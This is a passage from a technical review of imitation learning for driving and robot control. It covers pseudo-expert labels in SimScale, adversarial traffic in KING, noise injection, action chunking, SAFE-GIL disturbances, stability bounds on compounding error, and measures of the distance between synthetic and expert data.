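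The tracker itself also lowers the score. When Cheng and colleagues ran the human driver's exact path through it, the car scored 94.03, compared with 96.63 when it followed the path perfectly. On a harder set of scenarios, the scores were 85.96 and 91.61. So even a policy that reproduced the expert's path exactly would not drive exactly like the expert, and relying on the tracker to repair a jump is reasonable only while the jump is small.

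### Larger displacements

If the car is far from the driver's recorded path, that path is no longer a usable label. A car two metres to the side might be in another lane, and one 20 metres further on might be past the junction where the driver turned. A pseudo-expert has to supply the path instead.

In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two pseudo-experts for such cases. They started with about 100,000 recorded driving scenes and let a simulated car deviate from the driver's position by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres ahead or behind, and from the driver's heading by up to 20 degrees. They removed positions that the car could reach only by crashing or leaving the road. They produced the camera images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs and redraws it from any nearby viewpoint.

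The recovery pseudo-expert brings the car back to where the driver was a few seconds later. It searches all the human trajectories in the dataset for the one that best fits the required manoeuvre. Each trajectory a has a list m(a) containing its starting velocity, starting heading, end position and end heading, and m_r is the same list for the manoeuvre that the displaced car needs. The program chooses

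a* = argmin ‖m(a) − m_r‖₁

which is the trajectory with the smallest total difference between the two lists.

The other pseudo-expert is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It receives the exact positions of all vehicles and looks for the best path by its own criteria, without trying to drive like a human. The researchers discarded any trajectory from either pseudo-expert that caused a collision, broke a traffic rule or exceeded the vehicle's limits.

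Tian and colleagues describe the recovery trajectories as human-like. Each one is the path of a human driver, but that driver was on a different street with different traffic. The search compares speeds, headings and positions, and ignores the surroundings. If the original driver had been displaced to the same spot, they might not have tried to return to the recorded position. The recovery paths therefore resemble human driving in shape, but this is little evidence of their action fidelity.

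The researchers trained several policies on the real and simulated scenes together. LTF predicts a single path by regression, and DiffusionDrive is a diffusion policy. GTRS-Dense, which had a smaller and a larger version, scores 16,384 fixed candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score. The main benchmark, navhard, has 244 difficult real scenes and 4,164 rendered scenes, and scores each policy from 0 to 100.

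| Policy | Real data only | With recovery data | With planner data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

Both kinds of data helped every policy, and the planner data helped more. The gains were smaller on navtest, a benchmark of 12,146 real scenes that are more ordinary. LTF gained the most, rising from 81.5 to 84.4 with planner data.

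The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because it used 237,000 planner scenes but only 147,000 recovery scenes. The planner produced a valid path more often, so the same number of attempts yielded more data. Tian and colleagues also tracked the scores as they added simulated data in steps. The recovery data usually stopped helping earlier than the planner data, and at a lower score. The recovery data did better only in small amounts, and only for the larger GTRS-Dense. The researchers think the recovery data were easier to learn from at first because they resembled the real data, but became repetitive because every recovery in a scene leads back to the same recorded path.

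With planner data, LTF stopped improving and began to get worse when there was as much simulated data as real data, though it still scored well above what it achieved with real data alone. DiffusionDrive, which is about the same size, kept improving. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to LTF averaging manoeuvres, since the planner data contain several responses to the same original scene. This is plausible but not proven, because the two policies also differ in other ways.

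In the rendered scenes, LTF's sub-score for staying on the drivable area fell from 69.0 to 66.9 with planner data but rose to 71.1 with recovery data. This fits their explanation, since averaging the planner's varied paths could have lowered the score.

GTRS-Dense can learn from scores as well as from example paths. For the simulated scenes, the researchers dropped the pseudo-expert's paths and trained the policy only to predict how well each candidate path would score. The smaller version reached 46.9 and the larger one 48.0, slightly more than when the pseudo-expert's paths were included. In a test without simulated data, they dropped the human driver's paths from the real scenes, and the smaller version's score fell from 38.3 to 37.6 and the larger one's from 41.9 to 38.8. Imitation was useful when a real expert had driven the path but added little when an algorithm had generated it. ChauffeurNet's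 results were similar, in that it also drove best when it did not have to imitate every example.

### What the score leaves out

The planner data also made some policies drive less smoothly. In the rendered scenes of navhard, DiffusionDrive's extended comfort, a sub-score for smooth driving, fell from 72.8 to 31.9. The overall score rose all the same because of how the benchmark combines its sub-scores:

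score = (product of penalties) × (weighted average of the other sub-scores)

The penalties cover collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. Any of them can bring the score to zero. Comfort is one of several terms in the weighted average, so a policy can be much less comfortable and still score higher overall by crashing less.

Tian and colleagues attribute some of the lost comfort to the planner, whose own extended comfort in these scenes was only 25.4. On this account, the policy copied the planner's jerky driving. In the real scenes of navhard, DiffusionDrive's comfort fell from 79.6 to 59.6 with planner data but only to 76.9 with recovery data, which supports this explanation. But the planner's style can't be the only cause, because in the rendered scenes comfort also fell to 46.8 with recovery data, which consist of human paths. Perhaps training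 on large corrections makes any policy correct more abruptly. On the ordinary scenes of navtest, comfort hardly changed.

More generally, a rule-based score may favour a rule-based pseudo-expert. Tian and colleagues don't raise this concern, which is an inference from their design. They used the benchmark's score to select the training data. A displaced starting position had to be reachable by a path scoring at least 0.8 out of 1, and the pseudo-expert's path had to get full marks on every sub-score except progress. The pseudo-expert, PDM-Closed, chooses its paths by rules and costs, many of which probably resemble those in the score. It gets 100 for progress in both parts of navhard, while the human driver gets 87.4 on navtest. A policy that copies PDM-Closed learns to do what the benchmark rewards, whether or not a competent driver would do the same.

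Cheng and colleagues tested the same planner on nuPlan, where it evidently did well on rules while driving quite differently from a person. Its plans scored 46 out of 100 for agreement with the recorded driver, compared with 87 for their best imitation policy. Yet it scored 90 in closed loop when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted.

The score doesn't always rank rule-based driving above human driving. In the nuPlan test with recorded traffic, a replay of the human driver scored 94, more than the planner. On navtest, the human driver scored 90.3, more than any of the policies. Any bias would mainly affect the comparison between the two pseudo-experts, which differed by 0.4 to 3.1 points on navhard. It would matter less for the finding that both kinds of data improved on real data alone, because the recovery paths came from people.

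The rendered images may also have affected the results, because the simulated training data and most of the navhard scenes come from the same kind of rendering. A policy trained on such images may do better in the test partly because it has adapted to their defects. With planner data, DiffusionDrive gained 6.3 points in the rendered scenes and only 0.8 in the real ones. But the rendered scenes are also the ones with displaced cars, so the figures can't separate the effect of learning to recover from the effect of training on rendered images. Image quality also matters. When Tian and colleagues trained GTRS-Dense on equal amounts of well and poorly rendered scenes, the well-rendered ones gave a higher score in every comparison, by up to 1.6 points.

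### Changing the traffic instead of the car

Developers can also leave the policy's car on its usual course and alter the vehicles around it. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) did this in the CARLA simulator in *KING*. They first let a trained policy drive through ordinary traffic. A program then adjusted the other vehicles' steering and acceleration, step by step, to bring one of them closer to the policy's car. The program's objective also kept the other vehicles on the road and away from each other. With four vehicles to adjust, the program caused a collision in about 80 per cent of scenarios.

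A recording of a collision shows only what the policy did wrong, so it provides no label for what the policy should have done. The researchers therefore ran a rule-based expert algorithm through each scenario and kept those it completed safely. The algorithm found no safe solution for about 20 per cent of the scenarios, which left around 300. The researchers set aside a fifth of these for testing.

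The same expert had also produced the policy's original training data, so the expert's responses to the altered traffic were real expert actions, and only the range of situations changed. KING is therefore close to a pure test of better state coverage with action fidelity held fixed. Neither PlanTF, the best policy of Cheng and colleagues, nor SimScale offers such a test.

The original policy collided in all of the held-out scenarios, since the program had designed them to make it collide. After further training on a mix of ordinary and altered traffic, it collided in 29 per cent. With further training on ordinary traffic alone, it collided in 57 per cent, so part of the improvement did not come from the altered scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues included this control because the other vehicles follow fixed paths in the test, and a policy can avoid some collisions just by driving differently.

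A separate test on 82 routes through busy junctions is more convincing because its scenarios did not come from the same program. The original policy collided on 17.5 per cent of the routes and the expert on 3.7 per cent. The policy's collision rate was 19.5 per cent after training on more ordinary data, 8.1 per cent after the mix and 6.1 per cent after altered traffic alone. But the policy trained only on altered traffic completed less of its routes than the one trained on the mix (91.9 per cent compared with 94.4) and had a lower overall driving score. It may have become too cautious, as one would expect if all the new data came from dangerous scenes.

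Unlike the policy, the expert knew the exact state of every vehicle and could accurately predict the other vehicles' movements. Some of its responses may therefore depend on information missing from the policy's input, as the driver's braking did in the earlier pedestrian example.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the other vehicles in simulated scenes should respond to the car by training GTRS-Dense on two sets of scenes. In one set, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and in the other, a simple driver model made them keep a safe distance. The responsive set was smaller, with 120,000 valid scenes against 141,000, but it gave better policies. The smaller version of GTRS-Dense scored 44.4 with responsive traffic and 43.7 without, and the larger version scored 46.7 and 45.6. The differences are about a point, so responsive traffic had a real but modest effect. The test may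 understate this effect, because the researchers had already removed scenes in which the mismatch between the car and the recorded traffic led to a collision.

### Demonstrations with a missing action

Some demonstrations cover the right situations but omit part of the action. In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) wanted a robot gripper to control its stiffness, meaning how hard it pushes back when something stops it from reaching its target position. Low stiffness protects fragile objects. Stiffness is hard to record from a human demonstrator because it is a relation between force and position, and no sensor measures it directly.

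The researchers had 25 demonstrations that specified only positions, so they added the gripper's built-in stiffness to each one as a constant. The demonstrators had also ignored fragility and might, for example, command the gripper to close fully. The completed demonstrations therefore showed the robot how to pick up and move an object but not how to avoid crushing it.

The robot learned partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. The reward favoured reaching the target and penalised force. To avoid copying harmful actions, Kim and colleagues used a value filter. A function Q estimates how much reward will follow from an action a in a state s, and the robot imitates the demonstrated action only if

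Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the action its current policy would choose. They also switched the robot from the demonstrations to its own past experience once it succeeded often enough, in this task 65 per cent of the time.

In a simulated task of lifting a fragile block, the robot learned nothing useful without demonstrations. With demonstrations but no value filter, it kept breaking the block while it practised. Switching to its own experience did not make up for the missing filter, but with both methods it eventually succeeded in every test. The robot therefore needed the demonstrations to learn the movement, even though they harmed its learning of how much force to use. They could have both effects only because movement and force are separate parts of the same action.

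The comparison covers one simulated task, and the robot also learned from a reward. A policy trained by behaviour cloning alone could not learn that a gentler grip was better. It would reproduce the constant stiffness exactly, because the data contain no other stiffness.

### Why the driving experiments seem to disagree

Cheng and colleagues found that computed paths made policies worse, while Tian and colleagues found that paths from a rule-based planner were better than human ones. The two studies compared different things, so their results may not conflict, even though the first seems to favour staying close to the expert and the second seems to favour moving away.

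The nuPlan experiment compared a computed path with the path the driver actually took next. The driver's path could serve as a label because the displacements were small enough for the tracker to correct. In SimScale, the displacements were often too large for this, and an algorithm produced both options. Its human-like option was a path from another street that brought the car back to the recorded route, which is closer to nuPlan's computed path than to the driver's own. In both studies, an artificial return to the recorded route was the weaker option.

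The experiments also used different policies and scores. Some of SimScale's policies could represent several manoeuvres or learn from scores, and those gained the most from the planner's varied paths. LTF gained only 0.4 points more from planner data than from recovery data. The nuPlan score includes resemblance to human driving, while the navhard score consists mainly of rules that a planner can satisfy without driving like a human. Each score may therefore have favoured the kind of data that did better on it.

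A reasonable reading is that the driver's recorded path is the best label while the car is still close to it. Further away, a safe and varied response from a planner may be more useful than forcing the car back to that path, at least for a policy that can represent several manoeuvres. The distance at which the planner's response becomes more useful is unknown, because neither study varied the size of the displacement while comparing labels. Neither study tested what human drivers would do from the displaced positions. The scores show which data produced better driving by the benchmark's standards, but not how closely any of the labels matched what the expert would have done.

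## Can training data be too close to the expert's?

In most of the driving experiments, policies improved when they also trained on states the driver had never visited. A reason from control theory is that a dataset can match the expert exactly without determining whether a policy trained on it will keep the machine under control.

### A policy with zero training error

Consider a system with a single state x, its distance from a target, and a single action u:

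x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

Without control, the system's distance from the target, x, grows by 20 per cent at every step. The expert applies u = −0.7x, which gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the distance halves instead. If engineers record the expert only while the system is exactly on target, every recorded pair is x = 0 and u = 0.

A policy that always outputs u = 0 has zero error on these recordings, and on any number of further recordings of the same kind. But if a disturbance moves the system by 0.01, the distance after 30 steps is

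0.01 × 1.2³⁰ ≈ 2.4

The expert would have reduced the same disturbance to about 10⁻¹¹.

Every policy of the form u = kx fits the recordings equally well, but the system returns to its target only if k lies between −2.2 and −0.2. A single recording away from zero, such as x = 0.1 with u = −0.07, shows that the expert's k is −0.7. A rough estimate of k would be enough, since the distance to the target still shrinks by 30 per cent per step with k = −0.5. But if an algorithm filled in a badly wrong label, such as u = −0.01 for x = 0.1, the policy would learn k = −0.1 and the distance would grow by 10 per cent per step.

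Distribution fidelity is how closely a whole dataset matches the expert's data in states, actions and their frequencies. The recordings at x = 0 have perfect distribution fidelity, as would any number of synthetic copies, but they cover too few states to show how the expert corrects an error. Real recordings cover more states because wind, sensor noise and the expert's own imprecision move the system off target.

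### Incremental stability

A hanging lamp settles down after a push, while a broomstick balanced on a palm falls unless the hand moves to catch it. Incremental stability makes this difference precise. Run the same system twice, from starting states x₁ and x₁′ and with actions uₖ and uₖ′. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, at every time t,

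‖xₜ − xₜ′‖ ≤ C ρ^(t−1) ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + C Σₖ ρ^(t−1−k) ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖

where k runs from 1 to t − 1. The first term on the right says that a difference in starting states fades over time. The sum says that the effect of each difference in actions fades too, so small errors in the actions can only cause a small difference in the states.

In the example, the system under the expert's control satisfies the formula with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. A constant error of 0.01 in the expert's actions would move the state at most 0.02 from where it should be. The system on its own does not satisfy the formula for any constants, because differences grow by 20 per cent per step.

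A stable system under the expert's control can become unstable under a policy that resembles the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that compounding error stays limited if the learned policy itself makes the real system incrementally stable. The extra cost of running the policy is then at most

C (2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

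times its action error in the expert's states, where L limits how sharply the policy's action can change with the state. The factor does not depend on the length of the task. However, a developer who does not know how the system responds to actions cannot check whether a policy has this property.

### Limits of learning from expert data alone

For some systems, no learning method can overcome this lack of knowledge. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that are unstable on their own but stable under the expert's control. The learner receives n recorded trajectories and does not know the system's dynamics. Learning is non-interactive, meaning the learner cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more trajectories.

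The researchers construct a family of such systems in which it is possible to reduce the action error in the expert's states to about ε = n^(−s/k). Here s and k are the smoothness and the number of inputs of the function to be learned. Yet for every non-interactive method, the family contains at least one system on which the expected extra cost over T steps is at least

c · min(2^T ε, 1)

where c is a constant. The result covers behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and their rewards. It also covers policies that are random, change abruptly or remember the past.

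With ε at one in a million, 2^T ε reaches its cap after 20 steps. More recordings help very little, because if ε is 1/n for n recordings, each additional step doubles the number needed to keep the bound the same. Longer recordings do not help either.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it does not show that every unstable system is this hard. It also requires T ≤ ½ e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables, so a task of 100 steps needs at least 43 variables and one of 1,000 steps needs at least 61. The one-variable example above therefore illustrates the problem, but the theorem does not cover it.

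Simchowitz and colleagues describe an unstable one-variable system in which each step multiplies x by either ρ or −ρ, with ρ greater than 1. A policy can control this system without information about which multiplier applies. If it applies the right correction for one case and then for the other, x reaches zero within two steps, and the policy increases the error for at most one step.

The extra cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps T even in systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert. In this case, the theorem applies only to "simple" policies, which are smooth, have no memory and add the same kind of randomness in every state. For any method that produces such policies, the extra cost on some system in the family is at least a constant times 1.05^T ε, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

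The proof uses two systems whose expert recordings contain no information about errors in one direction. Let a be the policy's response to an error in that direction. If the policy matches the expert everywhere else, then for one choice of the proof's parameter, each step multiplies the error by 1.4 + a in one system and by a − 0.9 in the other. These factors differ by 2.3, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The error therefore grows in at least one system, whatever the value of a, and the recordings don't show which system the policy is controlling. A policy that does nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't match the recorded actions.

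The researchers also simulated a system of this kind. As they trained policies by behaviour cloning, the error on held-out expert data fell while the closed-loop error rose. Random actions eventually kept the system closer to the expert's path than the learned policies did.

If the expert stabilises the system, the policies are smooth and the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, the bound for plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to T, even if the system is unstable on its own. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by spreading out the states in which they record the expert.

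### Noise while the expert acts

DAgger collects data while the partly trained policy is in control. DART (Laskey et al., 2017) keeps the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's actions. It adjusts the noise to resemble the current policy's errors, so like DAgger, it alternates between training and collecting data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) shows that one round of data collection with plain random noise can be enough.

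As in Qiu and colleagues' method, the dataset stores the action the expert intended, π*(x). The machine executes that action with random noise added, instead of a push towards an obstacle:

π*(x) + σz

where z is random noise of size at most 1 and σ sets its strength. Some trajectories are noisy and the rest are clean, and the policy learns from both by behaviour cloning.

Suppose σ is 0.1 in the one-variable example. The noise typically moves the system about 0.07 away from its target, and each stored action is exactly −0.7x, so any noisy recording with x ≠ 0 is enough to determine the expert's correction. If the dataset stored the executed actions instead, the expert's corrections would typically be about 0.05 and the noise in the labels about 0.06. The policy could still learn the correction, but only by averaging over many recordings.

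Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee under three main assumptions:

- The system is incrementally stable under the expert.
- The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy are all smooth, and there is a limit to how sharply either policy's actions can change with the state.
- The noise is below a limit that depends on this smoothness.

Let J_run be the expected squared distance between the policy's run and the expert's, summed over T steps, with each step counting for at most 1. Let J_train be the expected squared action error on a training mixture that is half clean and half noisy, summed over the same steps. Then

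J_run ≤ c · T · J_train / σ²

where c depends on the system but not on T or σ. The growth is now linear in T instead of exponential. This does not contradict the lower bound for unstable systems, because the noise changes which states appear in the expert's recordings.

Doubling the noise divides the bound by four, as long as the noise stays below the limit. Under a further statistical condition, T and σ affect only a term that contains the square of J_train, so they matter less as the training error falls. Developers then need enough noisy trajectories, but gain little from adding more.

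The clean trajectories are necessary because noise also shifts the average path in a nonlinear system, where pushes to the left and right do not cancel exactly. Noisy trajectories alone would give the policy too little data on the expert's normal path. The researchers construct two experts that can be distinguished using one clean trajectory but almost never using noisy ones, at least when actions have many components. Any policy trained only on the noisy trajectories then has an error of at least order σ⁴.

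Plain random noise in the actions works because it moves the state in the same directions as a policy's mistakes, so the recordings contain the most corrections in the directions where errors would grow fastest. But steering noise only shows how a driver corrects steering errors, not how the driver reacts when a child runs into the road.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with trained policies as the experts. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, enough noise improved the cloned policy about as much as DAgger and DART did. For a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART could do worse than plain noise. The researchers say this is because the unfinished policy performed poorly in DAgger's runs and DART shaped the noise too aggressively.

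In HalfCheetah, noise with σ at 1 changed each component of the action by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies trained on the executed actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved. The share of clean trajectories mattered little once there were enough noisy ones.

### Action chunking

If a system is stable on its own, developers can change the policy instead of the data. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the machine executes them before the policy observes the state again. A policy can destabilise a stable system by reacting wrongly to each new state. If it reacts less often, the system has time to reduce the errors by itself.

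Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks keep J_run within a constant factor of the training error, however long the task is. The proof assumes that the policy would stabilise some model of the system, which need not be accurate. The guarantee also requires the machine to execute every action in the predicted chunk, not only the first. In a simulation of a robot arm hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Robot arms often suit this method because a low-level controller keeps the arm close to each commanded position.

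Chunking is dangerous if the system is unstable. In the one-variable example, an error would grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 during a chunk of ten actions. Chunking also led to very poor performance on HalfCheetah, which the researchers attribute to the same cause.

### Pushing the expert towards danger

Random noise rarely brings a careful expert close to an obstacle, because the pushes tend to cancel out. A hundred equal pushes typically move an object about 10 times as far as a single push if each is randomly to the left or right, but 100 times as far if all are in the same direction. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore pushes the expert in the most dangerous direction at each moment, again storing only the expert's intended action.

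To find this direction, they use the function l(x) introduced earlier, which is zero or less when the system has failed, and compute

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest l reached from x

V(x) measures how close the system will come to failure if the controls are as safe as possible and the disturbances as harmful as possible. If V(x) is zero or less, the worst disturbances will cause a failure whatever controls are used. During a demonstration, the program pushes the system in the direction that lowers V fastest. It draws the maximum strength of each push at random, up to a fixed limit, so that the demonstrations vary and are not always as dangerous as possible.

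Computing V requires a model of the system, and the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a wheeled robot with three state variables, the researchers used a grid of 101³ points, or about a million. A grid with the same spacing for six variables would have about a trillion. MPC-SafeGIL, a later method by Qiu and colleagues, needs only a simulator. It simulates 500 to 1,000 random sequences of actions, estimates the safest next action from the results, and pushes in the opposite direction.

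Qiu and colleagues' approximation is useful but far from exact. On a simple car model, the mean squared difference between their pushes and those computed on a grid was 0.19. If every push had its full strength of 0.5, the two methods pushed in opposite directions in about a fifth of the states compared.

Both papers report that the dangerous pushes made policies safer than plain behaviour cloning did. The table shows how often the trained policies failed under different limits on the pushes. Each limit is a fraction of the largest possible control action. A robot failed if it collided, and the aircraft failed if it left the runway.

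| Simulated system | Weakest pushes | Medium pushes | Strongest pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (Ciftci and colleagues) | 19% at 0.2 | 11% at 0.4 | 7% at 0.6 |
| Taxiing aircraft (Ciftci and colleagues) | 66% at 0.1 | 63% at 0.3 | 11% at 0.5 |
| Four-legged robot (Qiu and colleagues) | 37% at 0.3 | 34% at 0.5 | 19% at 0.7 |

Stronger pushes made Ciftci and colleagues' policies safer but less efficient. Among the wheeled robot's safe runs, the average cost rose by 6 per cent between the weakest and strongest pushes. Among the aircraft's safe runs, the typical distance from the centreline rose from about 3.1 to 3.8 metres. The comparison leaves out failed runs, so part of this increase may come from difficult starting positions from which only the safer policies succeeded.

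Ciftci and colleagues also tested a small real drone, with a human pilot as the expert. They flew each policy five times in each of four obstacle layouts. The policy trained by plain behaviour cloning crashed in 11 of the 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL policy crashed in none. The difference is clear, but 20 flights are too few to rule out a 10 per cent crash rate for the SAFE-GIL policy, because a policy with that rate would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing all 20 without a crash.

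Qiu and colleagues collected their drone demonstrations in simulation, with a planning program as the expert. In real flights, their policy avoided the obstacles in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 3 of 12 for plain behaviour cloning. The plain policy often backed away from an obstacle and then kept flying backwards, even when the way forward was clear. It had few training examples of fast backward flight to learn from.

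The evidence on random noise is mixed. Random noise did not make the wheeled robot or the four-legged robot safer. DART helped the four-legged robot somewhat but not the wheeled one. But random noise did help when Qiu and colleagues trained policies for a simulated racing car. On an unfamiliar track, the car travelled an average of 26 metres after plain behaviour cloning, 43 to 49 metres after training with random noise, and 68 metres after training with the dangerous pushes.

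These results are consistent with the theorem about random noise, which concerns the distance from the expert's path, not the number of collisions, and requires a smooth expert. The wheeled and four-legged robots learned from planning programs, which may switch suddenly from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. Zhang and colleagues mention such planners as a case where their assumption may fail. More independent tests would help, since the papers on SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL share two authors.

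### When the expert's own labels are unreliable

DAgger, noise injection and the two SAFE-GIL methods all widen state coverage while taking their labels from the expert. They therefore avoid having to estimate the right action, as SimScale's rule-based planner and methods that compute corrections by assuming continuous dynamics must do. But the expert's action is not always a good label.

The expert may perform poorly in unfamiliar states. In the racing experiment, the expert was a program that steered towards the nearest point on a planned route. It drove well near the route but gave overly aggressive commands elsewhere. DAgger collected the expert's actions in many states away from the route, and the resulting policy did worse than plain behaviour cloning.

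A human expert may also act differently because of the disturbance. A pilot who feels the drone drifting towards an obstacle may fly more cautiously than usual or learn to steer against the push. The stored action then depends on the pilot's expectations as well as the state. Suppose a steady push of 0.1 acts on the one-variable system, and a person learns to cancel it by applying u = −0.7x − 0.1. A policy that copies this person and runs without the push will settle at x = −0.2 instead of at the target.

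This problem should be smaller with noise injection, because random noise has no steady direction for a person to learn. But the most dangerous push usually has the same direction each time the system is in a given state, so a person could learn to compensate for it. A policy trained on that person's actions could then steer away from obstacles too strongly, which may be harmless in open space but could cause a collision in a narrow gap. The question doesn't arise in most of the experiments because their experts are programs. Ciftci and colleagues used a human pilot but did not report whether the pilot's actions changed under the disturbance.

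Strong disturbances can also make the demonstrations themselves unsafe. Suppose that the expert's action in the one-variable example can't exceed 0.7 in either direction. Against a constant outward push d, the expert can bring the system back only if

|x| < (0.7 − d) / 0.2

This limit is 3.5 without a push, 2 with a push of 0.3, and 0.5 with a push of 0.6. Beyond it, the system moves further away even if the expert uses full control. Ciftci and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues warn that pushing too hard can lead to states from which the expert can't recover. Recordings from such states are less useful for training, and a real machine may crash.

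Ciftci and colleagues found the best balance between safety and performance with disturbances of 20 to 30 per cent of the control range. They also suggest collecting demonstrations with a safety filter, a program that takes over when the expert is about to fail. This would protect the machine but make it less clear which action to store. The policy would learn to imitate the filter if the dataset stored the filter's action, and would learn an action that would have led to a crash if it stored the expert's.

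## How is the difference between synthetic and expert data measured?

Developers can measure how much synthetic trajectories differ from the expert's recordings before training a policy on them. Most of the many available measures can give a good result even when the dataset lacks something a safe controller needs.

### What to compare

A developer can compare synthetic and expert data on individual states, the actions taken in each state, whole trajectories, how often different situations occur, and physical consistency. A synthetic dataset can match the expert data in some of these respects and differ in others.

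Suppose an expert driver's car is 0.2 m left of the lane centre half the time and 0.2 m right of it the other half, and the driver always steers one degree back towards the centre. A synthetic dataset has the same positions and steering angles, in the same proportions, but pairs them the wrong way round, so the car always steers away from the centre. Comparing the positions alone or the angles alone would show no difference from the expert data, so the developer has to compare pairs of states and actions to find the fault.

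State-action pairs contain no information about order. Shuffling the frames of a recorded drive leaves every pair unchanged, but the car now jumps around the road. Order matters for any policy that receives past observations or outputs a planned trajectory.

The most direct way to check action fidelity is to compare actions taken in the same state. Two recordings almost never contain exactly the same state, so the developer has to decide which states are similar enough to compare.

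Measures that compare whole datasets avoid this difficulty, but they can give a poor score to data the policy needs. For example, synthetic frames might show a car half a metre off centre, where the driver never went, with exactly the correction the driver would have made. The synthetic and expert datasets would then have no states in common, so several measures would give the largest possible difference. A distance between whole datasets measures distribution fidelity, which is the wrong test for data that developers added to improve state coverage.

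### Common measures and a simple example

Suppose the expert's acceleration is 0 in 99 per cent of samples and −8 m/s² (an emergency stop) in the other 1 per cent. Dataset A leaves out the braking, so it contains only zeros. Dataset B adds 0.1 m/s² to every expert value, giving 0.1 in 99 per cent of samples and −7.9 in 1 per cent. A passenger would hardly feel the error in B, but a policy trained on A would never brake.

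Total variation adds up the differences in frequency:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. It is 0.01 for A. For B it is 1, the maximum, because B has no values in common with the expert. Its main weakness is that it ignores how far apart the values are. For continuous measurements, it also depends on how the developer groups them into bins. With bins 1 m/s² wide, centred on whole numbers, the result for B falls from 1 to 0.

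Matching an expert in total variation can also take a very large amount of data. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider a learner that has to reproduce the expert's distribution of total reward. They construct problems with S states and H steps in which (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 expert trajectories are too few to bring the expected total variation below about 0.18, even if the learner knows exactly how the system and the rewards work. With 11 states and 6 steps, this means that 99,999 trajectories are too few.

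They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of samples moved times the distance they move. For a single number, it is

W₁(p, q) = ∫ |F_p(x) − F_q(x)| dx

where F(x) is the share of samples at or below x. In A, 1 per cent of the samples are wrong by 8, so the distance is 0.08. In B, all samples are wrong by 0.1, so it is 0.1. The main weakness is that a serious error adds little to the distance if it is rare. For data with several components, the result also depends on the units, since a developer has to decide how many degrees of heading are as bad as a metre of position.

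To apply the Wasserstein distance to whole trajectories, a developer needs a distance between two paths. One option is the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and both can change speed but not turn back, it is the length of the shortest leash that lets them finish. Dynamic time warping also stretches and compresses time to align the paths, but it adds up the distances between matched points instead of taking the largest. Both measures can miss timing errors. If two cars follow the same line to the same stopping point but one brakes much later, the Fréchet distance between their paths is zero. Comparing positions at equal times avoids this problem.

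Maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar samples. If x and x′ are independent samples from p, and y and y′ are independent samples from q, then

MMD²(p, q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

MMD² is zero if samples are as similar between the datasets as within them. With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Its weakness is that it depends on σ. If σ is very small, every sample resembles only itself, and if σ is very large, MMD² depends almost entirely on the difference between the means. With σ = 1 m/s², the discrepancy (the square root of MMD²) is 0.014 for A and 0.099 for B.

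There is also a Fréchet distance between datasets, which is a different quantity from the one between curves. A neural network turns each sample into a list of features, and the measure compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these features. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give it as

FD(p, q) = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_q^½ Σ_p Σ_q^½)^½)

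Strictly speaking, this is the square of a distance. When each data point is a single number, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Applied directly to the accelerations, it is 0.64 for A and 0.01 for B.

The main weakness of the Fréchet distance is that it is zero between any two datasets with the same mean and covariance, however different they are otherwise. The expert's accelerations have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.80. A third dataset, with half its values at −0.88 and half at 0.72, has the same mean and standard deviation. Its distance from the expert is therefore almost zero, although it contains only gentle braking and gentle acceleration.

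In a classifier two-sample test, a developer trains a classifier to tell expert samples from synthetic ones, then measures its accuracy on samples it has not seen. An accuracy near 50 per cent means that the classifier found no difference, although a better one might. With equal numbers of each kind, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ TV(p, q)

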